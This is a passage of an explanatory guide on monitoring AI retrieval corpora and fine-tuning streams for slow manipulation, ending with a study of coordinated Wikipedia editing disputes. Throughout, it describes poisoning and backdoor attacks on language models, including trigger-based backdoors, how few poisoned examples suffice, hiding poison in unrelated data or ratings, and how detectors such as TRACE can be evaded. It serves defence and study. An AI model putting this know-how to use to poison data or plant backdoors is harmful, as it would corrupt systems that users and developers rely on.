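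Filters that check each retrieved document may also work less well than published tests suggest. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 evaluations of defences. At least eight used planted texts that contained the target question word for word, and twelve gave no false-alarm rate for the setting in use. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from such texts, the retriever still found 93% of them, but the share that one filter missed rose from 19% to 76%. An organisation that uses a filter therefore still needs to test its system's answers.

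### Choosing the questions

A question panel is a fixed set of questions that an organisation puts to the system after every update. Most should be questions that users often ask, that interested parties disagree on, or where a wrong answer could hurt someone. The organisation should keep some of the questions secret, because an employee or supplier who knew the whole panel could manipulate the knowledge base without changing the answer to any panel question.

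Questions about specific facts give earlier warning than questions about the overall verdict. If the heater page were the only document on the subject, the answers would probably change in these months:

| Question | Answer in January | Month of change |
|---|---|---|
| How much carbon monoxide did the laboratory measure? | 180 parts per million | April |
| Did the laboratory advise against indoor use? | Yes | June |
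| Has anyone died? | Yes, two people | August |
| How many poisonings have doctors linked to the heater? | 14 | September |
| Is the heater safe indoors? | No | Hard to predict |

The panel should count a shift from "180 parts per million" to "the documents do not say" as a changed answer, because deletions often show up this way. Such shifts are easy to dismiss as gaps in the store.

Each important question should also be asked in several wordings, since different wordings can retrieve different passages. Before reading the new answers, staff should decide what counts as more or less cautious, or as more or less favourable to a named company. Otherwise, they may see a consistent shift that isn't there.

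### Changing only the corpus

Comparing today's answers with answers saved last year mixes changes in the corpus with changes in the model. The solution is to keep dated snapshots and run the panel on both on the same day:

1. Build a search index from each snapshot, with the same program and the same way of cutting documents into passages.
2. Put every question to both versions, with the same model version, instructions and number of passages, and with web search turned off.
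3. Save the passages, the full prompt and the answer each time.
4. Have a person or a second model compare each pair of answers without knowing which snapshot either came from.

When a supplier withdraws the model, the organisation can run the replacement on both snapshots. It can also add a question at any time and immediately see how the system would have answered it from last year's corpus. As with drift measures, the older snapshot should be a frozen baseline.

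Korn spent about $460 to generate and judge 11,052 answers, or roughly four cents each. At that price, testing 500 questions on two snapshots would cost about $42. The judging model's labels matched people's 86.5% of the time, but its verdict that the system had both answered correctly and pointed out a contradiction in its sources was right only about half the time. People should therefore read at least the answers that appear to have changed.

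### A paired test on the answers

Suppose a consumer organisation asks a retrieval system the same 500 questions using snapshots of its knowledge base from before and after an update. After the update, 18 answers are less cautious about safety, 5 are more cautious and 477 are unchanged.

The sign test asks how often chance alone would produce such an uneven split. It ignores the unchanged answers and treats each of the 23 changes as a coin toss. The number of ways to get 18 or more heads in 23 tosses is 44,552, out of 8,388,608 possible sequences. Doubling that share, because a split of 5 to 18 would be just as surprising, gives

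p = 2 × 44,552 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.011.

The direction of the changes matters more than their number, as these results show:

| Less cautious | More cautious | Total changes | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 18 | 5 | 23 | 0.011 |
| 60 | 48 | 108 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 1 |

An alarm based on the number of changed answers can go off for a large legitimate update and miss a manipulation campaign. The update may change a hundred answers, some for and some against a given party, while the campaign may change only eight, all in one party's favor.

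The test assumes that the changes are independent, but several questions may depend on the same page. If the 18 less cautious answers all come from three edited pages, and the other 5 from five different pages, the split by page is 3 to 5, which is no evidence of a push towards less caution. Staff should trace the changed answers to the edited pages before they trust the p-value.

Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.01 and a new, independent comparison every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is up to 41%. To keep it below 5%, the weekly threshold must be about 0.001. Then 23 changes would have to split at least 20 to 3, so the 18-to-5 result would no longer meet the threshold.

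Adding weekly results together makes a small, steady push easier to detect. A 6 to 3 split in one week has a p-value of about 0.5, which is consistent with chance, but ten such weeks total 60 to 30, with a p-value of about 0.002. If staff check the running total every week, they need a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks, as the cumulative-sum test does.

The sign test is much less useful for single products. If the 500 questions cover 50 products with ten questions each, the threshold for each product must be about 0.001 to allow for the 50 tests. Even if all ten answers for a product change in the same direction, p is 0.002, which is still above that threshold. If someone's safety depends on an answer, staff should investigate a single reversal without waiting for a statistical test.

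### Answers that vary by chance

A model may give different answers to the same question, even when it is given the same passages. Developers can often reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, but Korn notes that GPT-5-mini accepts only one temperature value.

Random changes tend to go equally in both directions, so they mostly hide a campaign's effect rather than imitate it. Suppose a campaign makes 13 answers less cautious and nothing else changes. The p-value is then 0.0002. If ten other answers also change at random, five in each direction, the split becomes 18 to 5 and the p-value rises to 0.011.

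Running the panel twice on the same snapshot shows how much the answers vary. Asking each question five times and taking the most common answer reduces this variation. If the system gives an unusual answer 20% of the time, two single runs will disagree 32% of the time, while two five-run majorities will disagree 11% of the time. The organisation should save all five answers. If the share of answers calling the heater safe rises from 10% to 40% over a few months, the majority answer is still "not safe", but it is close to changing.

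### Tracing a changed answer to its documents

The quickest check is to compare the passages the system retrieved from the two snapshots and look for any that are new, missing or reworded. If the passages are identical, the change in the answer is probably random.

The next step is to remove passages one at a time and ask the question again. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a program that does this by replaying the saved prompt. In the paper's example, a system answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another calls Sydney the largest city but not the capital, and a third falsely calls Sydney the capital. The program hides each suspect passage in turn, and hiding the third suppresses the wrong answer the most. It then hides single sentences and phrases within that passage to find the shortest piece of text responsible. The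 method requires a log of the exact prompt, the answer and the position of each passage, but no access to the model's internals.

Removal fails if two passages support the same answer, because either one is enough. It also cannot reveal a deletion, since the text that mattered is no longer there to remove. Putting old passages back solves both problems. Here is how this might work for the question of whether the heater is safe indoors:

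| Passages given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Five from January | No |
| Five from December | Yes, with a window open |
| December's, without the maker's manual | Yes, with a window open |
| December's, without the heater page | Yes, with a window open |
| December's, with January's version of the heater page | No |

The last row shows that changes to the heater page were enough to reverse the answer. Staff can then test the page as it stood halfway through the year, and keep halving the interval. If the answer flipped only once, four such tests will find the edit where it changed. That edit may have worked only in combination with earlier ones, so it was not necessarily worse than the others.

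*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a program that also searches documents the system did not retrieve, because when staff delete five planted texts, five more may take their places. The program ranks the store's texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in groups, usually of five. It stops when half the groups no longer produce the wrong answer. It then scores each text by its similarity to the question, how well a model can predict the question from it, and how strongly it supports the wrong answer. It uses these scores to divide the texts into two clusters.

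Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin on seven datasets and 15 attacks, and report that it stayed accurate even when the store changed after the error. But they assume that users report errors honestly. The program always flags a cluster of texts as suspicious, so staff must first decide whether poisoning caused the error. Two of its three scores depend on how closely a text matches the question, so they would do little to identify a page that matched it just as well before it was manipulated.

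### TRACE and repeated words

TRACE, a program from June 2026, examines the retrieved documents before the model answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, designed it to find words that drive the answer in several documents at once. It measures a word's influence as

‖∇ₓ log P(y)‖,

where x is the word's vector and P(y) is the probability that the model produces a given text, y. The formula gives the rate at which a small change in the word's vector would alter that probability. TRACE works in two stages:

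1. It sets y to "Yes, the answer is:" and finds the most influential words in each document. It keeps words or phrases that recur in, say, four of the five documents.
2. It sets y to each of those phrases in turn and repeats the calculation. If the same influential words recur in, say, three documents, it raises an alarm.

The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so an organisation cannot run it on a closed model it rents. Chen and colleagues tested TRACE on six small open models and the three datasets from *PoisonedRAG*, with five planted texts per question. In a test on three of the models at the settings above, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It also identified at least part of the planted answer in 81% of attacks.

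If one question in 1,000 were under attack, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, not for blocking answers automatically. TRACE also can't distinguish legitimate agreement from coordinated deception. When at least three legitimate passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%, though that test had only 17 questions.

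TRACE depends on planted documents repeating the words that drive the answer. Chen and colleagues state that their tests do not cover attacks through a single document, and possibly do not cover those that paraphrase the answer. The heater campaign changed one page, and nearly half its edits added no words, so TRACE would probably miss it. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) found in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* that a false claim spread over several plausible documents leaves a weaker trace in each.

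A slow campaign with varied wording would also weaken the removal test, because no single passage would determine the answer. Staff could instead restore the old versions of several passages at once, starting with those changed by the same account or by linked accounts. This works however the manipulator words the edits, but it requires a sound baseline and a complete record of changes.

### Questions outside the panel and honest updates

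A panel provides no direct information about questions it leaves out. Suppose a campaign alters the answers to 20 of the 10,000 questions that users commonly ask. A random panel of 500 questions would contain one of those 20 on average, but has a 36% chance of containing none. Choosing questions whose answers a manipulator would want to change should improve these odds, but only if the organisation guesses well. The organisation can also replace part of the panel each month with questions from recent user logs.

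Many changed answers will be correct, and staff can judge them using the same controls and outside references they use for drift in the text. Suppose 18 answers have become less cautious, and 15 of them concern one maker whose products account for a tenth of the panel of test questions. A general improvement in product safety would be a poor explanation for that pattern, although the maker may have fixed a fault.

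## Checking a fine-tuning stream

Deleting a bad example does not repair a model that has already trained on it, whereas restoring an old document can repair a retrieval system's answer. The example's effect may also stay hidden for several rounds of training, because a few bad examples can have no measurable effect until enough others accumulate.

### How many examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. Researchers used to measure the share, which made very large datasets look safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase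 and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until a prompt contained the trigger, and then produced gibberish. Researchers call such a hidden, triggered behaviour a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

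The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger, and success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, whether the rest of the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another test, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to push the success rate above 80% at every dataset size. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The number needed also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. When they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth, the number rose from 20 to 90.

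*Gaperon* (2025) extends the finding to training runs of more realistic length. Its developers planted language-switching triggers in models trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The triggers worked at least 89% of the time in the smallest model and more than 98% of the time in the 8-billion- and 24-billion-parameter models.

These experiments all concern triggers, but a slow manipulator who wants a heater to sound safe does not need one. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) is closer to this case. It describes models trained on public discussions with planted comments that favoured one of two rival names. The table shows how much more often the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, chose the favoured name after this training.

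| Poisoned share of the training text | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 0.1% | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |

Here the slant increased with the amount of poison, with no sign of a threshold. But the share and the number of planted comments rose together, so the table can't show which mattered. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, removed more of the effect in larger models. Those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of it, while the smallest kept about 40%.

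### Five examples a week

A manipulator who needs 250 examples and has a year to plant them can add about five a week. If the stream receives 10,000 new examples a week, those five are 0.05% of the total. Staff who read a random 1% of the stream would see two or three of the 250 in a year, probably months apart, and would have no reason to connect them.

How the poison builds up depends on how the organisation trains. Some organisations start each round from the same original model and use every example gathered so far. If five poisoned examples arrive each week, the collection contains 50 after ten weeks and 90 after eighteen. If the GPT-3.5 Turbo figures applied, the first two monthly versions would behave normally and the backdoor would appear somewhere between the third and the fifth, even though that month's new examples would be no worse than the first month's. Souly and colleagues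 also found that poison worked best when spread evenly through a training run, which is roughly what a slow campaign produces.

Other organisations continue from the last version and train only on the new examples. This may give some protection, because later clean training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. But at 10,000 examples a week, that much clean data takes ten weeks to arrive, and in that time the manipulator adds another 50 poisoned examples. It is an open question whether small, regular additions of poison strengthen a backdoor faster than clean training weakens it.

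### Voting between models from different periods

An attacker who poses as many users can add almost any number of examples, but cannot easily add them in the past. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore proposed measuring attacks by time, with two quantities:

- **Earliness** is how long before the end of data collection the attack began: the last period of collection minus the period of the first poisoned item, plus one.
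- **Duration** is how long the attack lasted: the period of the last poisoned item minus that of the first, plus one.

If collection ends in December and the poison arrives between March and June, the earliness is ten months and the duration is four.

Their defence trains a separate model on each period's data and takes a vote among the most recent models. A short attack can corrupt only the models whose data it overlaps. Suppose ten monthly models classify the Veskar 40 as safe or unsafe indoors. Without an attack, eight output "unsafe" and two output "safe". A tie counts as "unsafe". In the worst case, the attacker controls every model trained during the attack and picks months whose models would have output "unsafe".

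| Duration of the attack | Votes for "unsafe" | Votes for "safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 2 | Unsafe |
| 2 months | 6 | 4 | Unsafe |
| 3 months | 5 | 5 | Unsafe (tie) |
| 4 months | 4 | 6 | Safe |
| 10 months | 0 | 10 | Safe |

The vote is guaranteed to withstand any attack of up to three months, however many examples the attacker adds. If each model trained on two months of data, a three-month attack could affect four models and change the result. In general, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 models, where n is the number of periods of data each model trains on.

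Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 news headlines, which monthly models sorted into 41 categories. With 24 models voting, a sizable share of the headlines had a guarantee against attacks lasting as long as six to nine months, and accuracy barely fell.

A campaign like the one on the heater page lasts twelve months, so it overlaps all ten models and the guarantee does not apply. Duration runs from the first poisoned item to the last, so the guarantee also fails if the attacker inserts only one item in January and one in December.

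Voting could still make a long campaign harder in practice. If 250 poisoned examples arrive evenly over ten months, each model gets 25, which is fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo needed in any of the tests at ordinary settings. The attacker would have to supply more examples or send them within about four months, and either would make the campaign easier to notice. This reasoning applies to backdoors with a threshold, but a general slant could bias all ten models slightly, which would also bias their vote.

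The method also has drawbacks. Votes are easy to count only when a question has a fixed set of answers, and old models contain no information about recent events. If the maker really fixed the heater, the vote could still come out as "unsafe" for about half a year.

### Checking examples before training

The simplest check is a quota on how many examples any one source may contribute. The quota should be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because in a stream of 520,000 examples a year, a limit of 0.1% would let one source supply 520, about twice the 250 an attacker needs. As with edits, the quota should limit the total rather than the weekly rate, and linked accounts should share one quota. If each source could contribute at most 20 examples on a topic, an attacker would need 13 sources to plant 250.

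A second check compares each new batch with a frozen baseline, using the same measures of stance, claims and sources as for a wiki. This comparison should cover each topic separately, over several weeks at a time. Five slanted examples about the heater would not show up in a weekly batch of 10,000, but if only 20 examples in that batch concern the heater, those five are a quarter of them.

Training a test model on a suspicious batch to see what it learns can be badly misleading, because the batch may only have an effect when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000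 ordinary number lists, written for users with other names, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

They argue that the model cannot learn whether the task (writing numbers) or the trigger (the name) goes with German, because every poisoned example contains both. The clean examples show the task without any German, which leaves the name as the best explanation. The effect also appeared without hidden signals. A model trained on 600 old-fashioned bird names rarely wrote like someone from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 modern names, it did so in 72% of its answers to Michael.

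This qualifies the idea that clean data makes little difference. It also means that an organisation should test a batch together with trusted data, by training one copy of the model on the trusted data alone and another on the trusted data plus the batch, then comparing the two. A week's five examples may do nothing by themselves, so the batch should include everything that a source, or a group of linked sources, has supplied so far.

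A third check estimates how strongly each example affects the model. Its influence score is

I = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the direction in which the training example pushes the model's error, gₜ is the same for a test question, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current parameters. A large score, positive or negative, means that giving the example more weight would noticeably change the model's performance on the question. The exact calculation is too slow for large models, so programs use approximations.

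Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, built a detector around these scores for models that summarise documents. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Score every example by its influence on 1,000 clean documents, and keep the top 20%.
3. Among these, flag summaries that reverse the document's sentiment, add toxic language, get facts wrong or portray demographic groups unevenly.

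The detector was tested on nine models and six collections of documents. In the standard test, 10% of the examples were poisoned. The detector found 90.4% of them, and 89.2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. When the attacker chose a mixture of high-, medium- and low-influence examples, the share the detector found fell to 73.8%.

All the poison was in one fixed dataset from the start, so the test provides little evidence about gradual poisoning. The paper's introduction includes an attack spread across batches, but the tables on adaptive attacks have no results for it. The proportion of poison was also far higher than it would be in a slow campaign. At the same error rates, a detector checking 100,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, would flag about 226 poisoned examples and 1,200 honest ones. People could read that many, but this would help only if they could recognise the poison.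 An answer that selects true but reassuring facts about a heater would pass all four content checks. The scores also depend on the test questions, so an organisation worried about heater safety would need to include questions about it.

### Comparing successive models

Some poison will get past these checks, so the organisation also needs to test each new model. Overall accuracy is a poor test because it can rise even when the poisoning succeeds. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) fine-tuned two small models to sort security alerts into harmless and malicious. They mixed in malicious alerts from a user called Alice that were labelled harmless. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 18% to 82.7% on ordinary test alerts, but the model also classified every malicious alert from Alice as harmless. Clean fine-tuning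 would have raised accuracy to 96%, but a team without a clean version for comparison could not have known that.

General measures of writing quality are no better. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's ability to predict clean text worsens roughly in proportion to a power of the poisoned share, so a campaign that makes up 0.05% of a stream would probably have little effect on this measure. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models that continued training on false facts at first defended them fluently, and their writing became incoherent only later. One still named Marseille as the capital of France after its other sentences had stopped making sense. Direct questions about facts would have exposed the problem much earlier, so the question panel should be run on every version.

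A panel covers only the questions someone thought of. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, describe a way to search more widely by comparing a fine-tuned model with the saved model it came from. The method needs only the models' outputs:

1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task, such as writing verse or dialogue, and measure how much their predictions of the next word differ.
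2. Pick the three tasks with the largest difference.
3. Collect 90 responses from each model on each of those tasks, and look for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the new model's responses but in none of the old model's.

The researchers fine-tuned 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama and half on Qwen. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which were meant to make it insert a name, a sentence or members of some category when it did one particular task. One model, for example, mentioned Guatemala in 87% of its verses. The method identified the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models, and raised a false alarm on one of 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time, it identified the right task for 45.

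The poison arrived in a single round of fine-tuning, and gradual poisoning would make the choice of the older model crucial. The method measures the difference between two sets of predictions, p and q, as

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m),

where m is the average of p and q, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Suppose the original model gives "no" a probability of 90% when someone asks whether the heater is safe indoors, and each monthly version lowers this by five points until it reaches 60%. Comparing each version with the one before gives six differences of 0.001 to 0.003, which add up to about 0.011. Comparing the last version with the original gives 0.063. The organisation should therefore keep the original model and compare every new version with it as well as with the previous one.

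Over a year, though, training on clean examples also changes a model a great deal. When Sun and colleagues drew the clean examples from 40 or 100 kinds of task instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from 8 out of 12 to at most 2. Checking ten tasks instead of three restored it to 8, but generating the responses took 3.3 times as much computation. A better comparison is with a second model trained only on vetted examples. In one of their tests, signals that used such models put the right task among the top three for all 108 Llama models, but this requires clean examples of the same task, which an organisation may not have.

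The search for new phrases can also miss some manipulations. In an earlier test, an attack that rotated between five names for the same thing escaped detection. A campaign that teaches a model to leave out a warning adds no new phrase to find. Staff could reverse the third step and look for phrases that only the old model uses, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

Thota and Nilizadeh propose a different test for summarising models. It makes small changes to a document's opening sentences and measures how much more often the summary then leaves them out. Clean models scored 3.0 on average and poisoned ones 8.2 or more, and a threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly, even in the mixed-influence attack. The test depends on these models' tendency to rely on the start of a document, so it may not work for a chatbot.

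### Feedback and model-written examples

Checking who wrote each example can miss some ways of manipulating a fine-tuning stream. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and cite earlier work that planted a backdoor through the human ratings used in training. A rater can influence the stream without writing anything. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about the heater, calling it unsafe in 900 answers and safe in 100, and the developer trains on every answer that a user marks as good. If honest users mark a tenth of each kind, the stream gets 90 "unsafe" answers and 10 "safe" ones. An attacker who marks another 80 "safe" answers as good brings both counts to 90. The model wrote all 180 examples, so their style doesn't reveal the manipulation. The log therefore has to record who rated each example,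 and quotas have to apply to raters too.

Developers also have models write training examples, which could pass poison from one model to the next. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, found that ordinary poison rarely spreads this way. Fewer than 0.1% of the examples written by poisoned models contained the planted content, mainly because few prompts touched on the poisoned topic (at most 0.24% in the collections they examined). But when they hid the poison inside examples on unrelated subjects, it spread far more often and affected the next model about as strongly as the first.

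The reassuring result may not hold for a specialised company. If a heater maker has its support model write thousands of practice answers about heaters, a large share of the prompts will concern the topic a manipulator would choose. Reading the answers may not reveal manipulation, since the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment passed on a preference for German without containing a word of it. This transfer appears to require both models to have the same starting point, so using an unrelated model to write the examples should prevent it, though that model may have slants of its own. In either case, the lineage should record which model version wrote each example, so that if version 7 turns out to be poisoned, staff can find everything it contributed to versions 8 and 9.

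## Investigating an alarm and repairing the corpus

Most alarms are false, even when the monitoring works well. Suppose an organisation watches 10,000 topics and manipulators are targeting 10 of them. Its monitoring detects 90% of the manipulated topics and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of the alarms are real.

Expressing the chance of manipulation as odds makes it easier to update with later findings. Before the alarm, the odds that someone is manipulating a given topic are 1 to 999. An alarm is 90 times as likely on a manipulated topic as on an honest one, so it raises the odds to about 1 to 11. Suppose staff then find that linked accounts made most of the changes, which is true of 60% of manipulated topics but only 3% of honest topics that set off an alarm. This multiplies the odds by 20, to 1.8 to 1, or a probability of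 64%. A finding changes the odds only if it adds to what the alarm already showed, so the disappearance of independent sources from a topic doesn't count again if it was what set off the alarm.

### An order of inquiry

The cheap checks that clear many false alarms should come first. A full investigation of all 109 alarms, at two days each, would take 218 working days. If a half-hour search for relevant news clears 70 of the false alarms, the total falls to about 85 days. A sensible order is:

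1. **Rule out news and policy changes.** Staff look for a redesign, a court ruling or a new safety standard, and for changes in the corpus's own rules. A new ban on local newspapers as sources for deaths would explain the August edit to the heater page, along with similar edits to many other pages.
2. **Replay the topic's history.** They compare the current text with the frozen baseline and find the edit behind each lost or altered claim, with the reason its author gave.
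3. **Check each source.** This includes the sources that the topic no longer cites. On the heater page, the saved laboratory report still supports the figure that April's edit removed.
4. **List the authors' other work.** The list should contain everything they did, not just the edits that look suspicious.
5. **Ask an independent expert.** For the heater, this could be a gas safety engineer with no ties to the maker or its competitors.
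6. **Record the reasons.** Staff write down what they checked and why they closed or confirmed the alarm.

A real event doesn't rule out manipulation of a topic, because a manipulator can take advantage of the event. The recall of the Veskar 40 might justify milder wording about newer heaters, but it doesn't explain why the measurement from the old ones is gone. Staff should therefore check whether the event explains each changed claim.

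Staff should compare the authors' other work with that of other editors. For example, if 19 of an account's 22 edits about one maker's products favoured the maker, staff should find out how often other editors of the same pages favoured it during the same period.

The expert should receive both versions in random order, without dates or authors' names, because someone who knows which version is under suspicion will tend to find faults in it. The December version reads smoothly and contains no false statement, so a layperson might prefer it. An engineer would be more likely to notice that a page on gas heater safety gives no measurement of the gas.

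The record should also include closed alarms. If products from one maker set off three alarms in two years, and staff close each for a different plausible reason, a fourth alarm deserves a more thorough investigation.

### Coordination, rule-breaking and wrong text

An accusation of manipulation often combines the claims that accounts coordinated, that they broke rules, and that the resulting text is wrong. These claims require different evidence, and each can be true without the others.

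| Case | Did accounts coordinate? | Did they break rules? | Is the text wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pro-Animal Wikipedians | Yes | No, according to Brazilek and colleagues | Factual, according to the same researchers |
| 4hgoat's network | Yes | Yes | One-sided, though it included accurate statements |
| An honest editor cites a study that a journal later retracts | No | No | Quite possibly |

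The dispute over Wikipedia's coverage of Israel and Palestine shows how easily people confuse the three. In January 2025, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee barred eight editors from the topic. *Wikipedia Bans Eight Editors, Six of Them Anti-Israel* (The Jewish Press, 2025) classes six of them as anti-Israel and two as pro-Israel. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports that the committee also created a penalty that limits an editor to making at most a third of their edits on the topic in any 30 days. The committee voted 8 to 6 against banning one editor from the whole site, but left a suspended ban in place.

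The committee judges editors' conduct, not the content of articles, so it ruled only on whether the editors had broken the rules. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American advocacy group that campaigns against antisemitism and supports Israel, also drew a conclusion about the text, calling it "imperative" for Wikipedia to start undoing the harm the editors had caused.

### The ADL's 30 editors

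The ADL's *Editing for Hate*, published in March 2025, accused at least 30 editors of working together to highlight criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. The ADL had looked for editors who changed the same kinds of pages within a short time of one another, then compared them with three other groups of 30.

| Group | Messages naming another member, over one year | Edits within an hour of another member's on the same page, over ten years |
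|---|---|---|
| Suspected editors | 1,012 | 71,855 |
| Most active on the Israel–Hamas war page | 234 | 45,925 |
| Most active on the China–US relations page | 36 | 4,961 |
| Random sample of very active editors | 6 | 486 |

The right-hand column is weak evidence because the ADL chose the suspected editors for their closely timed edits. These editors were also, on average, more than twice as active as the other groups. If two groups spread their edits over the same pages and hours, the one with twice as many edits could have up to four times as many close pairs by chance. The suspected group had only 1.6 times as many close pairs as the war-page group, and the difference was smaller over the most recent year.

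The difference in messages is larger and harder to explain away, but editors also mention one another when they argue. Wikipedia encourages public discussion and forbids private coordination. The ADL inferred from the timing that the editors probably coordinated on other sites, but these figures cannot show that.

The Wikimedia Foundation said its initial review of the ADL report had found conclusions that the data did not support, and that the ADL had not contacted it before publication (Washington Examiner, *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias*, 2025). The foundation was still working on a more detailed analysis.

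Shira Klein, a historian who has studied Wikipedia, objected on different grounds. In an opinion piece in The Forward, she argued that the ADL had not shown, as it would need to, that articles regularly present ideas outside broad scholarly opinion as fact. A University of Ottawa historian who had previously written an academic article with Klein disagreed in a letter published in The Forward, *ADL report on antisemitism on Wikipedia is accurate*. Counting edits cannot settle which of them is right about the text, so specialists would have to compare the articles' claims with the scholarly literature.

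### Evidence from outside Wikipedia

An earlier report than the ADL's also alleged that Wikipedia was biased against Israel. In reply, The Signpost (2024) pointed out that the site keeps careful logs of edits, editorial discussions and administrators' actions. These logs are very useful for checking whether someone broke a rule in public, but they do not include private messages on other sites.

The committee's findings of coordination relied partly on such outside evidence. In December 2024 it sanctioned three editors in a case involving a chat server run by Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group. The Jerusalem Post reported that the committee accused editors of making edits after people had requested them elsewhere. In April 2025 it banned two more editors from Wikipedia for coordinating off the site, based on evidence unconnected to that server. A public sockpuppet investigation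 into the same two editors and two others closed without action, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025). This suggests that private evidence can establish coordination when public edits cannot, although the bans may also have made the investigation less urgent.

The case also shows how an investigation can lose track of evidence. Someone sent the committee a 244-page dossier about the chat server through an anonymous download link, but one member did not open the link for security reasons. Another member wrote that someone had forgotten "a couple emails out of literally thousands". Since January 2025, a coordinating member has given each pending matter a tracking number.

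### The accusations of late 2026

The ADL's *Damage Done*, published in October 2026, examined what the sanctioned editors had left behind. According to Israel National News' *ADL* (2026), it found that coordinated activity had fallen by about 95%, but 19 accounts were still active, 11 of them newly identified. The ADL accused these accounts of rebuilding articles so slowly that no single edit attracted attention. It also found that nobody had systematically reviewed the banned editors' work, and that 91% of one banned editor's work on six prominent articles was still in the live text.

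The lack of a systematic review is a reasonable complaint regardless of the articles' quality. The 91% figure is harder to interpret without knowing how much of other editors' work survives on the same pages. Text may survive because nobody checked it or because those who did found it sound.

The ADL also reported that the 11 new accounts had made the most recent edit on about six in ten of 229 articles, and treated this as control of the current text. But the most recent edit may have changed only a comma. Tracing each word to the account that added it would better show who wrote the text, though not whether the text is wrong.

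Tech for Palestine made the opposite accusation in *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (November 2026). The report lists 17 efforts over 20 years to make Wikipedia more favourable to Israel. Tech for Palestine says nine are still active, but believes Wikipedia's editorial controls have limited their effect. It also says that none of the ADL's claims held up when it checked them, and that the allegation of collusion rests on meaningless correlations.

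Its count, like any list of known campaigns, covers only efforts that somebody made public. The 17 also include editing courses, which can be coordinated without breaking any rules. Tech for Palestine, accused of organising edits itself, replies that the ADL's data show only 260 edits in eight months, none of them to the core articles on the conflict. If this is correct, it limits how much those edits could have changed, but it doesn't rule out coordination, since the 4hgoat network made only 163 edits.

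Both groups are parties to the dispute, so neither can serve as the independent expert. The Arbitration Committee's decisions are good evidence that some editors coordinated outside Wikipedia and that editors on both sides broke rules, but they are not evidence that all 30 of the ADL's suspects acted together or that any particular article is wrong. An organisation with a similar case should record separate findings on coordination, rule-breaking and the accuracy of the text. It can use the first two to decide whether to block an account, but should base any changes to the text on what the best sources support.

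### Reverting an edit or rebuilding a page

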